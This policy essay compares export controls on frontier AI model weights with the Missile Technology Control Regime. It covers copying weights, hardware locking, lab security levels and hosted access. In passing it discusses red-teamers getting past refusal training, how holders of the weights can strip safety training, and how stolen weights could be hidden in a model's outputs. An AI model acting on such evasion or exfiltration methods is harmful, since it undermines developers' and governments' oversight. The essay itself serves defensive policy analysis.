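The best way to measure the danger would be to give two groups of beginners the same laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, letting one group use an unrestricted model and the other only the Internet. If the first group did much better, the model would have supplied something that the beginners lacked. A model's high score on an exam cannot show this.

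Weapons engineering has a similar gap between describing a weapon and building one. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. In at least one category, every model produced information that US arms export law would probably control. But nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the law controls much information that has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

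The argument for strict control is harder to make because a model is most complete as a tool for computer attacks, where the scale of the harm is uncertain, and least complete for biological weapons, where the harm could be enormous.

### Carrier or warhead

The MTCR restricts vehicles that deliver weapons of mass destruction and leaves the weapons themselves to other agreements. According to OTA, treaties and international norms already heavily limited trade in the weapons, while countries freely sold each other aircraft and short-range anti-ship missiles.

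Strict control of the carrier makes sense, even though it causes no mass destruction without its payload, because a long-range ballistic missile is not much good for delivering anything but nuclear weapons. The Wisconsin Project explains that such a missile is too expensive to be practical for conventional explosives and too fast to deliver chemical or biological agents effectively. A government that acquires one therefore gives its neighbours reason to suspect that it wants nuclear weapons.

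The suspicion can be wrong. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) lists Saudi Arabia and South Korea among the countries that have powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction. Spector argues that if such countries have convincingly given up those weapons, their missiles pose no immediate problem of mass-destruction weapons, although they can still be destabilising. On this view, the missiles Saudi Arabia bought from China matter much less than they would if it had such weapons to put on them.

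The founders chose to be strict about delivery systems. According to CSIS, they could have treated missiles like fighter aircraft, which countries sell widely, but they treated them like the nuclear weapons that missiles might carry. OTA also points out that a truck or a small boat can deliver a nuclear weapon, and that no international regime could control trucks and small boats.

In a computer attack, a frontier model can be both carrier and warhead, since it can write the harmful code and get it into the target's network. In a biological attack, it would be more like an adviser to the people making the warhead, since it would neither be the agent nor spread it.

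Export law already deals with that kind of advice. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that US rules control unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The rules also forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide any service that they know may help a biological weapons programme. Officials restrict particular information and help, so a microbiologist does not need a licence simply for having knowledge that could be misused. However, whoever holds a model's weights can get more advice as often as they like, without the developer ever knowing what they asked.

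Wanting a frontier model also reveals almost nothing about a buyer's intentions, since banks, hospitals and universities all have ordinary uses for one. Wanting a missile is much more suspicious, which is partly why Category I applies regardless of the buyer's purpose. For models, the case for ignoring purpose has to rest entirely on what the holder could do with them.

### Deriving a threshold from a harm

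The MTCR's founders based the 500 kg payload threshold on the weight of a crude nuclear weapon. Regulators could set a similar threshold for models by choosing a particular harm and working out what help an attacker would need to cause it.

The second step is the difficult one, because a model helps some people more than others, whereas a rocket that can lift 500 kg can do so for anybody who knows how to launch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes a team of ten specialists and that a model lets three people do it. If the three are experienced scientists, the model has saved them some time and recruitment, but if they are students with no laboratory training, it has made the attack possible for a new kind of attacker. The same weights might help the scientists in this way but not the students, so no single figure can describe how much they help.

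A model's maximum capability is also harder to establish than a rocket's maximum range. Engineers can calculate the greatest range that a rocket's design allows, and even a skilled operator will not get much beyond it. A test of a model shows only what the testers got it to do, and somebody else may get more out of it later with better tools, better instructions or further training. If officials set a capability limit, a model that tested below it might still be able to exceed it.

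Even a figure with a sound physical basis can go out of date. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a 2020 defence of looser American rules for drones, argued that many modern drones meet the Category I definition without posing the kind of nuclear threat it was meant to prevent. The weight of a crude bomb had not changed, but drones that could carry one had become common and useful for other things. The figure took about three decades to go out of date for drones, and one for AI models would probably do so far sooner.

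Officials could still base a rough threshold on a carefully chosen set of tests. But they would have to judge which abilities are too dangerous to hand over, and revise that judgement often, whereas they can look up a warhead's weight. The American rule of January 2025 avoided this problem by counting the computing used in training, which reflects how much effort went into a model but indicates very little about what harm it could do.

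### Three models

A developer can train a frontier model to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer keeps the weights and sells hosted access, this training does some good, although Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past such defences more than 70% of the time. If the developer hands over the weights, officials should give no credit for this training, because the new holder may be able to remove its effects. Officials could give some credit for a safeguard that is harder to undo, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, if tests confirmed that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge.

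Officials should therefore judge the same frontier model without safeguards in both cases, and they need more evidence than its being one of the most capable models in the world. For computer attacks, there is a fair case for strict treatment if tests show that the model can carry out an attack on well-defended, critical systems from start to finish with little expert help. For biological weapons, the model should be compared to expert technical assistance. That can also justify a refusal, but the evidence has to show that the model would get people past the laboratory work that now stops them.

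A narrow biological design model, by contrast, is a component for people who already have most of the system. Developers train it on biological data to propose new proteins or other molecules, and it usually cannot plan a project or explain to a beginner what to do next. Its user needs to know what to ask for and how to make and test the result. Case-by-case review therefore suits it better than a presumption of denial.

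A narrow model is easier to control by ordinary means, because its training data give officials a clue to its purpose. A model built around data on dangerous pathogens might even deserve the strict treatment the MTCR gives a rocket stage. Vaccine researchers might want that model too, so officials would need evidence about what it adds to an expert's abilities before refusing to allow its export.

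## Copying weights and the ban on exporting missile factories

MTCR members occasionally license the export of a complete rocket, but never of a factory that makes them. Speier (1997) explained in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* that it would be senseless for a regime against the spread of missiles to create new suppliers of them. Unlike a country that buys 30 missiles, a country that buys the factory can keep making more and sell them to customers the original supplier would have refused.

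A model's weights are a finished product, but whoever holds them can make as many copies as they like. If that turns every buyer into a supplier, governments might have reason to ban exports of weights without even rare exceptions.

### The cost of a copy

A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

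Kimi K3's compressed files would take about 3.5 hours to copy. Missiles are much slower to supply. A country needs hundreds of experienced people to build its first one, and each further missile takes more metal, fuel and labour. Each one, weighing several tonnes, then has to be shipped to the buyer.

Copies can also multiply. Suppose everyone who has the 1 TB model sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours. After ten rounds, or about 22 hours, one copy has become 1,024, and every sender still has the model. By contrast, Saudi Arabia could have passed on the missiles it bought from China only by keeping fewer for itself.

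Using the copies is more expensive. Each rented server costs about $382,000 a year, so running all 1,024 copies at once would cost around $390 million a year. But each new holder pays for its own server, so the expense does little to discourage the person handing out the file.

### Copying a model and making the next one

One objection is that a missile factory gives its owner a missile industry, while someone who copies a model gets only that model, not the data and methods used to make it.

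American negotiators cared a good deal about this difference in 1993, when Russia was selling India rocket engines and the technology to make them. According to Speier, Russia agreed that July to limit its engine exports and halt the transfer of production technology. The transfer reportedly continued for another six weeks, by which time it was 60–80% complete. Diplomats were still able to stop part of it because it was slow, but they would not have that chance with a file that takes two hours to send.

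How much the reply matters depends on what a government fears. If it fears that more countries will learn to build frontier models, exporting weights does limited damage. If it fears that a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon, copying the weights is enough to spread the danger. Newer models will soon surpass that model, but it will keep any dangerous ability it has.

### An AI developer's factory

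The closer counterpart of a missile factory is what a developer uses to make models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names computing power, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress. The table matches these, and the people who work with them, to terms in the MTCR Annex.

| What the developer uses | Closest MTCR term | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A computing cluster set up for training | Production facility | Loosely, because most clusters can do other work |
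| A single AI chip | Production equipment | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Training code | Software specially designed for a production facility | Well, if the code has no other use |
| Unpublished methods and records of experiments | Technology, as technical data | Well |
| Training data | Technology, or perhaps a material | Unclear, and Category I has no materials |
| Engineers who teach a foreign team | Technology, as technical assistance | Well |

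The cluster is the hardest item to cover, because equipment with another use is not "specially designed". A cluster that trains a model this month can run finished models or simulate the weather next month. The Annex also has a looser term, "usable in", for anything suitable for a purpose, whether or not it was designed for that purpose. A ban on AI factories that used this term would cover nearly every large data centre.

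Methods fit the definitions much better, but they are harder to contain. Scher cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 GPUs provide. Such an innovation may take only a few lines to write down. Others can be shown to work only in large experiments, which are easier to notice.

Speier says the factory ban covers complete production technology as well as complete facilities. On that reading, the AI equivalent would be a ban on exporting a developer's whole training operation, meaning its code, data and unpublished methods, with or without engineers to explain them. This would probably be a small burden on the leading closed-weight developers, since they already have every reason to keep these things from competitors.

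### Models that do AI research

The distinction between product and factory is less clear when the product can do research. Scher reports that the leading companies are working to automate the work their own engineers and researchers do. People still matter in that work, but Scher expects it to shift substantially from people to AI within several years.

If a model can do much of this work, anyone who obtains its weights gets labour that a developer otherwise has to hire. This is close to what the MTCR calls technical assistance, which includes "skills" and "working knowledge". Unlike a visiting engineer, who can teach one team at a time, the model can be run in as many copies as the holder's chips allow.

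Computing power then becomes the main constraint. Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing, but will need only computing once models are good enough at research. If each copy needs eight chips, a small country with one eight-chip server can run one copy, while a government with 100,000 chips could run 12,500. The government would need to keep many of those chips for experiments, and Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing slows research. Still, countries that already have large clusters would benefit most, whereas a missile factory most helps a country that has no missile industry.

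The MTCR Guidelines ban exports of whole production facilities outright, but members apply a presumption of denial to Category I technology and individual pieces of production equipment. A model that speeds up researchers but still depends on them is closer to the technology than to a facility, so a presumption of denial suits it. The case for an absolute ban would be much stronger for a model that could produce its own successor on a suitable cluster without expert staff.

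Models that can build their own successors may not be far off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and quotes the head of Anthropic as saying that AI may be only a year or two from building the next generation autonomously. A government writing a rule now would do well to include a stricter tier for such models, even if that tier is empty at first.

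### Promises about copies

Under the MTCR Guidelines, the government of a country that buys a missile promises not to replicate it, and the buyer can use the missile without doing so. But someone who runs a model has to copy it from disk into the memory of every server that uses it, and will probably want a backup. A licence for weights would therefore have to permit some copying and specify which machines could hold the model and where those machines could be.

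The promise not to pass on "replicas" or "derivatives" would need a definition of "derivatives". A version of the model with further training is clearly a derivative. A new model that the buyer trains on the first model's answers (distillation) is a less clear case, because it contains none of the original weights.

Either promise would be harder to verify than to write. If a country buys 40 missiles and can show inspectors only 39, the inspectors know that one is unaccounted for. With a licensed file, inspectors can confirm that it is where it should be, but that doesn't show whether there is another copy elsewhere. Giving each customer a slightly different version would help the supplier trace a leak, but only once it had obtained the leaked copy.

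The exporting government would find it even harder to meet its own duty to ensure that the model was used only for the stated purpose. It would need to know what people were asking the model to do every day on computers in another country. A hospital that obtained a model to summarise patient records could use it to look for flaws in someone's network without any visible change to the building or equipment.

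### Locking weights to a machine

The most promising answer is to send the weights in a form that works only on approved hardware. The developer encrypts the file, and the customer's chip sends a signed message, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. If the developer verifies the message, it releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the customer's own software cannot read.

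*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU to support this kind of protection and describes two ways to go further. Manufacturers could tie a model to tiny physical differences in one chip, so that it runs correctly only there. They could also build the weights permanently into the silicon. A product with such a chip might qualify for the MTCR's exception for parts that a buyer cannot separate, remove or duplicate, if nobody found a way to read the weights out. But the manufacturer would have to make a new chip for every version of the model.

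People disagree about how well the available protection works. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that current hardware can protect weights, and cites a system that runs a company's private model in a protected area on the user's own device. But it concedes that most such protection is still limited to ordinary processors, whereas large models run on GPUs. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a GPU can still recover readable weights directly from its memory. Thiergart and colleagues add that manufacturers do not design against physical attacks.

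For exports, the pessimists have the better argument, because the foreign customer has the machine in its own building and can take it apart. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short of what rival states would need to trust them.

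Their own figures show how much a single device matters. They suggest that inspectors test a random one in every thousand finished devices for tampering. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 of them, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

If the attacker had tampered with just one device, the chance of detecting it would be 0.1%. Random inspection could catch a country that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model, but it would almost certainly miss one that wants to copy a model's weights.

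Aarne and Petrie propose adding a separate processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, so that others can verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. The supplier's government could then check which jobs the chip had run, which could help it police the stated end use as well as copying. But an international body would have to agree on the design and supervise the factories. Scher says the closest precedent for a related idea, chips that run only approved models, is the technology meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

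A simpler device, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, might come sooner. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what AI security most needed. Such a module came eighth in importance, and wider use of the protected computing that chips already offer came fourth.

For now, locked hardware could make a supplier reasonably confident that a foreign bank or hospital won't extract the weights, since it has little reason to attack its own servers and its government would probably punish it for doing so. Locked hardware offers much less protection against a government that wants the weights for itself. This is a reason to treat some buyers differently from others, which Category I does not do.

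### Exports that never pass through customs

MTCR members have already had trouble controlling exports that consist only of information. In 2003 they agreed to develop national procedures for controlling transfers of missile technology by email, over a network or in conversation. *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (Héau and Brockmann, 2024) explains that customs officers cannot inspect such exports and that companies struggle to keep track of them. Storing a controlled drawing on a foreign server can count as an export, even if the drawing stays within one company, but governments apply the rules differently and the members have published very little guidance.

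Many violations come from ordinary office habits. According to Héau and Brockmann, employees of the American company 3D Systems emailed controlled aerospace designs to a subsidiary in China between 2012 and 2019, partly to get price quotes. The company's system then backed up the emails to a server in Germany. The US government alleged 151 violations, and the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million, although there was no sign that anyone meant to help a missile programme. Investigators got their first leads from a customer who came forward and a federal agent's visit to the company.

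Other cases were deliberate. Jonathan Soong, an American who was supposed to screen customers for export compliance, sold flight-modelling software to a Beijing university through an intermediary and arranged for the university to receive the passcodes. A court sentenced him to 20 months in prison. In Norway, an appeal court found that a professor had broken export rules by collaborating with Chinese scientists on hypersonic flight research. The court objected more to the collaboration itself than to the resulting articles.

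*Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025) argues that this kind of transfer is especially dangerous because it is "only needed once", and proposes a third MTCR category for missile knowledge. Weights also need to be transferred only once, but in one respect they are easier to guard than missile designs. Thousands of engineers routinely send one another drawings, which are small files. A frontier model's weights are an enormous file that few people have reason to move, so a company can reasonably investigate every attempt. Unpublished training methods are much more like the drawings.

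### Theft and the security of laboratories

Licensing has no effect on someone who steals the weights. Missiles can also be moved without a licence. Speier recounts that in 1996 someone in Russia illegally exported eight Scud launchers and 24 to 32 missiles to Armenia. But a stock count would show that the missiles were gone, whereas a company whose weights have been stolen still has them and may not notice the theft.

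Discussions of this risk usually rely on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. It has five levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises:

| Security level | Whom it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable states and similar institutions |
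| 5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which is not enough to keep out a determined state. It also describes a breach at Anthropic that April, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is different from taking its weights, but the incident is still worrying.

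The companies' plans have been modest. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that in 2025 Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted such protection, and doubted that any company would have it in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4.

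Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for level 5, which they aim to make achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The most valuable models would run on a network with no outside connections. There, the weights would sit in enclaves whose hardware limits how fast any data can leave. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, removing a 1 TB model would take 93 days, and at a tenth of that speed, two and a half years.

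This works well for a model that a company uses only for its own research. A popular commercial service has to send out far more data. If 100 million customers each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, about 1,600 words, the answers add up to 1 TB a day, as much as the model. A thief might then hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the model's outputs to catch this, with the aim of slowing a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

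A strict export rule could still reduce theft indirectly by limiting the number of data centres that hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each data centre has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. With ten independent sites, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40%. Foreign sites may also be harder for the developer to supervise.

A government could instead allow exports only to sites that meet a certain level of security. But if the leading companies are at about level 3 at their own sites, requiring level 5 abroad would amount to refusing every application until 2028 at the earliest.

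## Civilian use, space rockets and selling a service instead

Most people use frontier models for ordinary work, such as drafting a letter, fixing a program or summarising a report. The most common objection to a strict rule is that it would treat this overwhelmingly civilian product like a missile. MTCR members faced the same objection about space rockets, which most buyers want for launching communications and weather satellites, but still put the rockets in Category I.

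### Why space rockets are in Category I

According to the MTCR, the technology in a space launch vehicle is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. Both need powerful stages, a way to separate them in flight and accurate guidance. The owner of a space launch vehicle would still have to add a warhead and a re-entry vehicle to make a weapon, but would already have most of the difficult parts.

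A space programme can also hide a missile programme. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) warns that a country can buy space launcher technology from commercial suppliers, disguise missile work as commercial space activity, or build launchers in case it wants missiles later.

The MTCR Guidelines state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not help a country deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nearly any rocket that can reach orbit could help with that, so on a literal reading the condition removes most of this assurance. It would still cover satellites, ground stations and launch services, but not launchers.

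Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, read the promise more generously and complain that the United States hardly ever used this exemption. It treated launcher programmes begun after 1987 as weapons programmes, even in countries with no nuclear weapons and a good record on arms control. In their view, the United States turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, which it relaxed only in January 2025.

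This reading is reasonable, because officials can ignore a buyer's stated purpose for a rocket and still ask whether its country has, or is seeking, a warhead to put on it. A buyer can break a promise about purpose within a week, years before a country starting from nothing could build a nuclear weapon.

The argument from identical technology is even stronger for AI models. Converting a launcher into a missile takes engineers and flight tests, whereas someone who holds a model's weights only has to give the model different instructions. But safe buyers would be harder to identify, because a country that wants to use a model for computer attacks doesn't need a warhead programme that other governments could look for.

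### India's cryogenic engines

In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with the Soviet space organisation Glavkosmos for the upper stage of a satellite launcher. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), ISRO would pay 235 crore rupees (about $120 million) for two finished stages, the technology to make more, and an option to buy another three. The engine was cryogenic, meaning it burned extremely cold propellants, in this case liquid hydrogen and oxygen.

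Such an engine is a poor choice for a missile. Hydrogen boils at about −253 °C, so a crew cannot keep a missile fuelled with it and ready to fire for long. But Category I depends on an engine's total impulse, and the stage held 12.5 tonnes of propellant. If the exhaust left at about 4,500 metres per second, a typical speed for hydrogen and oxygen, the total impulse was:

12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds

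The threshold is 1.1 million, so the stage exceeded it about fifty times over.

On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations, banning licensed American exports to them, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) said that Washington might waive the sanctions if the deal ended. The head of Glavkosmos called the sanctions retaliation for the loss of the contract by General Dynamics, an American company. Reibel's *Procurement of Launch Vehicles and Services* (1992) reports this charge but agrees with the American position that civilian and military rockets have virtually identical capabilities.

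Russia gave way in July 1993. It told India that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from transferring the technology and production equipment. In return, according to Speier, the United States made Russia a partner in the space station and allowed Russian rockets to launch satellites with American components. Those concessions were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Russian space programme, more than the Indian contract.

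India still got its engines. FlightGlobal reported that Russia would supply seven flight-worthy engines instead of two, but without the technology. An Indian minister confirmed this to parliament, although The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* noted that Indian scientists said they already had the drawings. The new deal fitted the missile rule fairly well, since members may occasionally export a finished Category I engine but should not export the means of making it.

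ISRO then developed its own engine, and almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to the launcher. The Indian engine failed on its first flight in April 2010. It succeeded on 5 January 2014, when it helped put a 1,982 kg satellite into orbit. *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, counted India as the sixth nation to prove the technology.

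The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* argues that India should have reached this point two decades earlier, and names the denial of technology as a major reason for the delay. Export controls probably don't account for all twenty years. If Speier's figures are right, India had received more than half of what it was due before the transfers stopped. The Space Review says a court case against an ISRO scientist also did the cryogenic programme significant harm, though the case was eventually dismissed. India could fly its launcher with Russian engines in the meantime, so the denial delayed its independence from foreign suppliers without stopping the programme.

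### Brazil's launcher

Suppliers had much stronger grounds to suspect Brazil. In 1979 it set out to build its own satellites, a launch site and a rocket called the VLS, which drew on sounding rockets it had developed with American help. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) recounts that the chief of staff of the armed forces chaired the commission in charge. In the mid-1980s, two Brazilian companies began developing ballistic missiles from the same sounding rockets. One, the SS-300, was meant to carry 1,000 kg for 300 km. Brazilian engineers also reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds, and Brazil had a programme to develop a nuclear weapon.

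In 1989 the European company Arianespace was bidding to launch two Brazilian satellites. To make its bid more attractive, it offered Brazil rocket engines and the ability to manufacture them. The United States persuaded the French government not to approve the transfer. Bowen writes that by the early 1990s the members' embargo had brought Brazil's VLS rocket to a "virtual stand-still", and that guidance was a particular problem.

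Brazil tried to get around the embargo. Furniss quoted the VLS manager as saying Brazil had been forced to buy some parts on the international black market and had nearly mastered guidance. Bowen was sceptical because in 1996 Brazil still lacked the technology to complete the guidance system.

Brazil changed course in 1994, when it put a civilian agency in charge of its space program. In October 1995 it passed an export control law and joined the MTCR. The members required it to end its SS missile projects before joining but let it keep the VLS. Bowen thinks the embargo contributed to this change, along with better relations with Argentina and Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. He traces all of it to the country's return to civilian rule.

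Brazil planned to launch its rocket for the first time in 1985 but did not do so until 1997. Export controls explain only part of the delay, because the planned date was two years before the MTCR began and budget cuts also slowed the work. The 1997 launch failed, as did a second in 1999. In 2003 an engine ignited by accident on the launch pad and the third rocket exploded, killing 21 engineers and technicians, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil Missile Milestones*.

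Denying Brazil the technology probably helped to end a real missile programme, though it also set back the civilian launcher. In India, denial delayed an engine that hardly anyone would have put in a missile. Officials who ignore a buyer's purpose should expect to stop some missile programmes and to delay some civilian projects that pose little risk.

### Selling a launch instead of a rocket

The American campaign in 1989 targeted Arianespace's engines, not its offer to launch Brazil's satellites. Brazil could keep using space without a rocket of its own. In February 1993, while the VLS was stalled, an American Pegasus rocket launched the first Brazilian-built satellite.

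Reibel wanted to turn this into a general bargain. The Outer Space Treaty gives every country the right to use space, but a country doesn't need its own launcher to exercise that right, and the world would have far too many launchers if every country built one. He therefore proposed that all countries be assured access to peaceful launches on reasonable terms. Pikayev, in *Global Control System*, discusses the similar idea of offering discounted launches to countries that give up missiles.

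Hosted access is the AI equivalent of selling a launch instead of a rocket. An AI provider keeps its weights and can refuse a request or close an account, much as a launch company keeps its rocket and can inspect a satellite and refuse to fly it. The customer gets much of the benefit without owning something it could later use for another purpose. Hosted access also largely avoids the copying problem, because customers never receive a file they could pass on.

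A supplier can even offer the service in the customer's own country. Bowen describes a September 1995 agreement that let Russia and Ukraine take converted nuclear missiles to foreign sites for space launches, provided they notified the United States first and kept ownership and control of the rockets. Critics worried that it would be hard to control a foreign site and prevent technology from being diverted. An American company that runs its model in its own data centre in Brazil would be in a similar position. Its customers there would have only hosted access, but the weights would have left the United States and would need protection from the host government as well as from thieves.

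The comparison is weaker when the model's answer is itself dangerous. A satellite customer cannot use its launch to hit a city, but an attacker with hosted access may be able to obtain code for a cyberattack or advice about a pathogen without having the weights, if the provider fails to recognise the request as dangerous.

Providers also have much more to inspect. A launch company might fly a few dozen payloads a year, and its engineers can examine each one for weeks. An AI service with 100 million customers who each make ten requests a day would receive a billion requests daily. If its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 100,000 harmless requests to review every day. The provider would have to rely mostly on automated checks, and determined attackers would look for ways past them.

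Buying a rocket launch doesn't show a customer how to build a rocket, whereas a customer can use a hosted model's answers to train another model. Providers can limit this by watching for unusually heavy use, but a customer with many accounts may be hard to spot.

Hosted access to a model is safer than handing over its weights, because a provider that discovers an attack can improve its filters and check its records for similar requests.

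The customer, however, remains dependent on the supplier. Russia abandoned its contract with India when the United States offered Russia something better, and a provider could likewise cut off a hospital or a ministry because of a dispute between governments. Reibel proposed assured access, and the assurance is as important as the access itself. He also observed that having a launcher gives a country political status. Governments may want their own models for the same reason, in which case a promise of good service would not satisfy them. The legal status of hosted access is also unsettled, because there is a dispute over whether it is itself an export.

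### Rockets or aircraft

Crewed aircraft can carry nuclear weapons too, but the MTCR does not cover them. The phrase "other than manned aircraft" appears four times in the Guidelines. Horowitz (2017) says they are excluded because aircraft are a ubiquitous technology that export regimes cannot control.

Horowitz pointed out that, under the Category I rule, the United States found it harder to sell a NATO ally an unarmed Reaper drone than an F-35 fighter. American officials have since begun to review drones much as they review aircraft. CSIS calls the founders' decision to treat missiles like nuclear weapons rather than fighters a "choice between analogies".

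Advocates of a rule for AI models face a similar choice:

| | Space rockets | Crewed aircraft | Weights of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few | Many | Few |
| Civilian demand | Narrow | Very broad | Very broad, but mostly for hosted access |
| Service that can replace ownership | Launches | Flights and charters | Hosted access |
| Treatment | Presumption of denial | Outside the MTCR | Undecided |

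On the supply side, closed frontier models are more like rockets. A handful of companies hold the weights, and governments know who they are, so controlling the weights is not obviously impossible. While there are so few suppliers, the market is not too large and established to control, as the founders argued the aircraft market was.

Demand for models is much more like demand for aircraft. Airlines, farmers and air forces all buy aircraft, and a government can learn little about whether a buyer wants nuclear weapons from an order for either an aircraft or a model.

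If governments treated models like aircraft, they would still control who could buy them. They license exports of fighters case by case, considering who the buyer is and what it intends to do. That kind of review suits most frontier models better than the rocket rule. The rocket rule makes more sense for a model that tests have shown could help cause mass harm, because the weights could be stolen even from a trustworthy buyer.

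### The cost of ignoring purpose

Few countries have ever wanted to buy a space launcher. Reibel recounts that in June 1992 the US Commerce Department listed the launcher programmes that worried it, which were those of Brazil, China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa, along with programmes in the Middle East. Refusing all of them affected perhaps a dozen governments, which could still buy launches.

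More than a billion people use AI, but most would never notice a rule about weights because they use hosted models. The rule would mainly affect organisations that want to run a model on their own computers. For example, a hospital may be unwilling to send patient records abroad, and a foreign army will not want an American company to see its plans. Under a presumption of denial "regardless of purpose", the hospital's good reason would barely help its application.

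The developers' own foreign data centres could be a bigger problem. If sending weights to a company's own data centre in Singapore counts as an export, the company might have to serve its Asian customers from the United States. The United States would then need enough chips and electricity to serve much of the world. The distance would matter little. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200,000 km per second, so the 27,200 km round trip between Singapore and San Francisco adds about 0.14 seconds to an answer that may take several seconds to write.

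A rough calculation shows when such costs might be worth paying. Suppose that a government refuses 1,000 harmless applications and each refusal costs the applicant $10 million in lost benefits. The total cost is $10 billion. If the refusals reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, they are worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than:

$10 billion ÷ 0.01 = $1 trillion

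A severe pandemic could easily cost more than that, but most computer attacks would not. Suppose hosted access gives the refused applicants 90% of what they wanted. The refusals then cost only $1 billion, and the catastrophe would have to cost more than $100 billion to justify them. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for refusing weights depends on a reliable service to replace them.

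Strict export controls can also harm the supplier's country. Wilson and Swope argue that strict American policy encouraged allies, including South Korea, to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology, while doing little to stop the spread of missiles. An ally that cannot get American model weights may likewise seek them from another country.

Strict rules also cause resentment. Brockmann and colleagues report that critics have long called the MTCR an exclusive cartel that holds back emerging economies. Some of this criticism faded after 2004, when the UN Security Council required every country to have effective export controls. It returned more recently with a China-sponsored General Assembly resolution about the undue impact of export controls on peaceful uses of science and technology. If a few rich countries refused to share AI models, they would face the same complaint, probably from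 many more people, because AI is useful in many more jobs than rockets are.

### Promoting the exports that a strict rule would block

A presumption of denial would also conflict with an American programme to sell AI abroad. President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with AI models, data systems and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. In the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), an under secretary said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

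Groups of companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups, including Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had changed "AI" in the programme's name to "SI", for "super intelligence". Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit among the benefits for approved groups.

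A faster review can still end in a refusal, so the programme and a Category I rule could formally coexist. In practice, some American officials would be recommending a package to foreign governments while others applied a presumption against licensing part of it. The conflict would be smaller if the packages included the weights only of less capable models, or provided frontier models only through hosted access, which lets customers use a model without receiving its weights.

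Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a different criticism of the programme in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They argue that the government should use it as a tool of economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The United States used such statecraft in its 1993 agreement with Russia, offering access to the launch market and the space station in return for a promise of export restraint. It could similarly offer chips, credit and assured hosted access to countries that agree to protect American weights and adopt export controls of their own. Those countries would have little reason to agree if American companies were already free to sell them everything on offer.

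## What the missile rule achieved and how it was loosened

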